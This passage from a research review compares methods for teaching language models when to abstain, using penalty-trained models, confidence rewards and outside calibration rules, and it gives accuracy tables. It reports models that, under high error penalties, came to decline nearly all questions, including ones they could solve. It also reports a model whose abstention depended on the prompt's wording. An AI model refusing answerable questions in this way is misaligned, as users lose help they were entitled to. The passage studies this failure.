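| Training penalty | Threshold | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy of answers |
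|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

Models trained with higher penalties were more cautious, and the one trained with a penalty of 10 scored best when the penalty for an error was 10 points. But at penalties of 2 and 5, the model trained with the next lower penalty did slightly better than the one trained with the matching penalty. Each model therefore suits a range of penalties, and its results don't establish that it follows an exact threshold.

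These models also beat RLCR with an outside threshold, by 18.6 points per 100 questions at a penalty of 10. RLCR's coarse confidence reports may explain part of this gap. It abstained on 13.3% of problems at a threshold of 83.3% but 54.7% at 90.9%, which suggests that many of its reports were exactly 90%. In the RLEC study, all of RLCR's reports were multiples of 10%. A small correction to the reports could therefore have let the program accept many more right answers.

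Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model with a varying penalty stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points for the separate models. They suggest that it learned to act on the average penalty of 3.6. This policy is easy to learn because a model that ignores the stated penalty has the same expected reward as if every error carried the average penalty.

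This result from Mohamadi's team complicates the explanation behind RLEC, because their training algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, also left out the division when they trained Qwen3-14B and found no consistent gain. Dropping the division is therefore not enough on its own. Terven's team used RLEC's rewards with b fixed at 1, a setting that also failed in the RLEC study. Mohamadi's team may have stopped training too early, at 150 steps compared with roughly 590 for RLEC.

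High penalties for wrong answers can also make a model stop answering. On logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 20 ended up declining everything. With a penalty of 10, the model declined 97% of the easy puzzles early in training before it recovered. Che and colleagues explain how this can happen. A model can learn that answering earns points only by trying to answer. If most of its early answers lose points, it answers less often and has fewer chances to learn which questions it can solve. Developers often penalise a model for drifting from its original behaviour, but this penalty also has less effect as answers become rare. Within ten training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model in Che and colleagues' experiment stopped answering questions it could still solve.

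They solve this by having the model answer every question and report its confidence, then applying the threshold when people use the model. Wu, Liu and colleagues had also switched to this approach after Explicit Risk Thresholding failed. Averaging a rescaled version of their reward over all thresholds, so that training doesn't depend on any particular one, gives 2cy − c², where c is the reported confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is 2cp − c², which is highest when the model reports its true chance of being right (c = p).

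### Applying the threshold outside the model

A program can also apply a threshold to a model that has had no such training. Moon made each model answer every question, then asked it in a new conversation whether the answer was correct. Moon took the probability of the reply "True" as a raw measure of confidence and used questions with known answers to convert it into an estimated chance of being right. The program gave the answer only if that chance exceeded the threshold. Coverage can't rise as the threshold rises, because each answer's estimated chance of being right stays the same at every threshold.

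The table gives the averages for 12 model checkpoints and compares this method with the prompt that includes the "I abstain" line.

| Threshold | Outside rule: answered | Outside rule: accuracy | "I abstain" line: answered | "I abstain" line: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 71% | 7% | 82% |
| 75% | 17% | 82% | 9% | 84% |
| 90% | 4% | 89% | 8% | 81% |

At a threshold of 50%, the outside rule scored clearly higher, mostly because it let through many more answers that were worth giving. At 75%, the two methods' scores were too close to tell which was better. At 50%, the outside rule achieved about 39% of the gain that perfect selection would have made over declining everything. At 75%, it achieved only about 10%.

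These results depend on calibration questions that resemble the test questions. When Moon calibrated the rule on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at a threshold of 75%, the rule led to answers on 29% of the questions and a lower score than declining them all would have earned. When calibrated on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the rule was too cautious, but at a threshold of 50% it still beat the "I abstain" line. A likely reason is that the models have learned less about PopQA's obscure subjects, so the same raw confidence means a lower chance of being right there than on TriviaQA.

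A better confidence measure helps but doesn't remove this problem. Terven and colleagues trained a second version of Qwen3-14B to judge the original model's answers. On TriviaQA, across thresholds of 65% and 85%, using these judgments instead of the original model's recalibrated confidence raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the share of wrong answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On another dataset, NQ-Open, the judgments again did better than the recalibrated confidence, but declining every question would have scored higher.

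### When the model learns the prompt

Moon also tried to train OLMo 3 7B to follow the outside rule itself. The training examples used thresholds of 50% and 90%, and contained an answer if the recalibrated confidence was above the stated threshold and "I don't know" otherwise. After training, the model answered 31% of test questions at a threshold of 50% and almost none at 75%. But it answered only 17% at a threshold of 30%, where it should have answered the most.

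At the 75% threshold, the model answered 1% of questions, but it answered more than 93% when the prompt included "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question. The request for brevity doesn't change the threshold or the facts, so the model had learned to abstain in response to a particular prompt. When the prompt stated penalties instead of thresholds, the model also didn't answer less often as the penalty grew.

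Training on four thresholds partly fixed this. Coverage fell steadily from 64% at a threshold of 30% to 5% at 75%, and the model almost never declined a question at one threshold and then answered it at a higher one. But the request for brevity still raised coverage to 93%. A model can therefore respond sensibly to new thresholds and still depend on the exact form of the prompt.

The RLEC study leaves this possibility open because it uses the same prompt template in training and testing. Its tests are worth repeating with a request for brevity, a paraphrase of the threshold, and the equivalent penalty. Moon's results don't show that this kind of training always fails, because the same method worked better on Qwen2.5 7B. At a threshold of 75%, that model scored more than it would have by declining everything, although it had seen only 50% and 90% in training.

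### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | What the developer needs | Extra work for each decision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the model's own beliefs | Several probability reports per case, but no outcomes | None, or a second model to check for missing costs | New payoff structures |
| RLEC | 30,000 questions with checkable answers, and about 1.2 million sampled replies | None | Hard factual questions; untested wording |
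| A separate model for each penalty | Checkable answers and one training run per penalty | None | No free choice of threshold |
| Outside rule | Labelled questions similar to those in use | One more query to the model | A change in the type of question |

An outside rule needs the least data. For OLMo 3 at a threshold of 75%, Moon found that 100 labelled questions were too few to beat declining every question, 200 were enough, and 2,540 improved the results only slightly more. An outside rule is therefore the natural first choice for a clinic or company that handles one kind of question and can check a few hundred answers. It is also the only one of the four methods that guarantees a consistent response to the threshold, because the program ignores how the user words the request.

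For a yes-or-no decision with numerical costs, a program could prevent both failures in the decision benchmark. It would ask the model for a probability before mentioning the costs, so the costs couldn't affect its estimate. The program would then compare that probability with the threshold. Elkan recommended a similar separation in 2001. In the penalty tests, an outside rule raised all ten models' scores on the hardest questions, but not above zero.

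Training is more useful when the costs are given in ordinary prose and a program can't easily extract them. Even then, the model could extract the costs and a program could do the arithmetic, reporting any missing cost instead of guessing it. Yamin and colleagues didn't include this combination, which would be a good baseline for their routed system. If it matched the routed system's accuracy, most developers would have little reason to train a model to do the final calculation.
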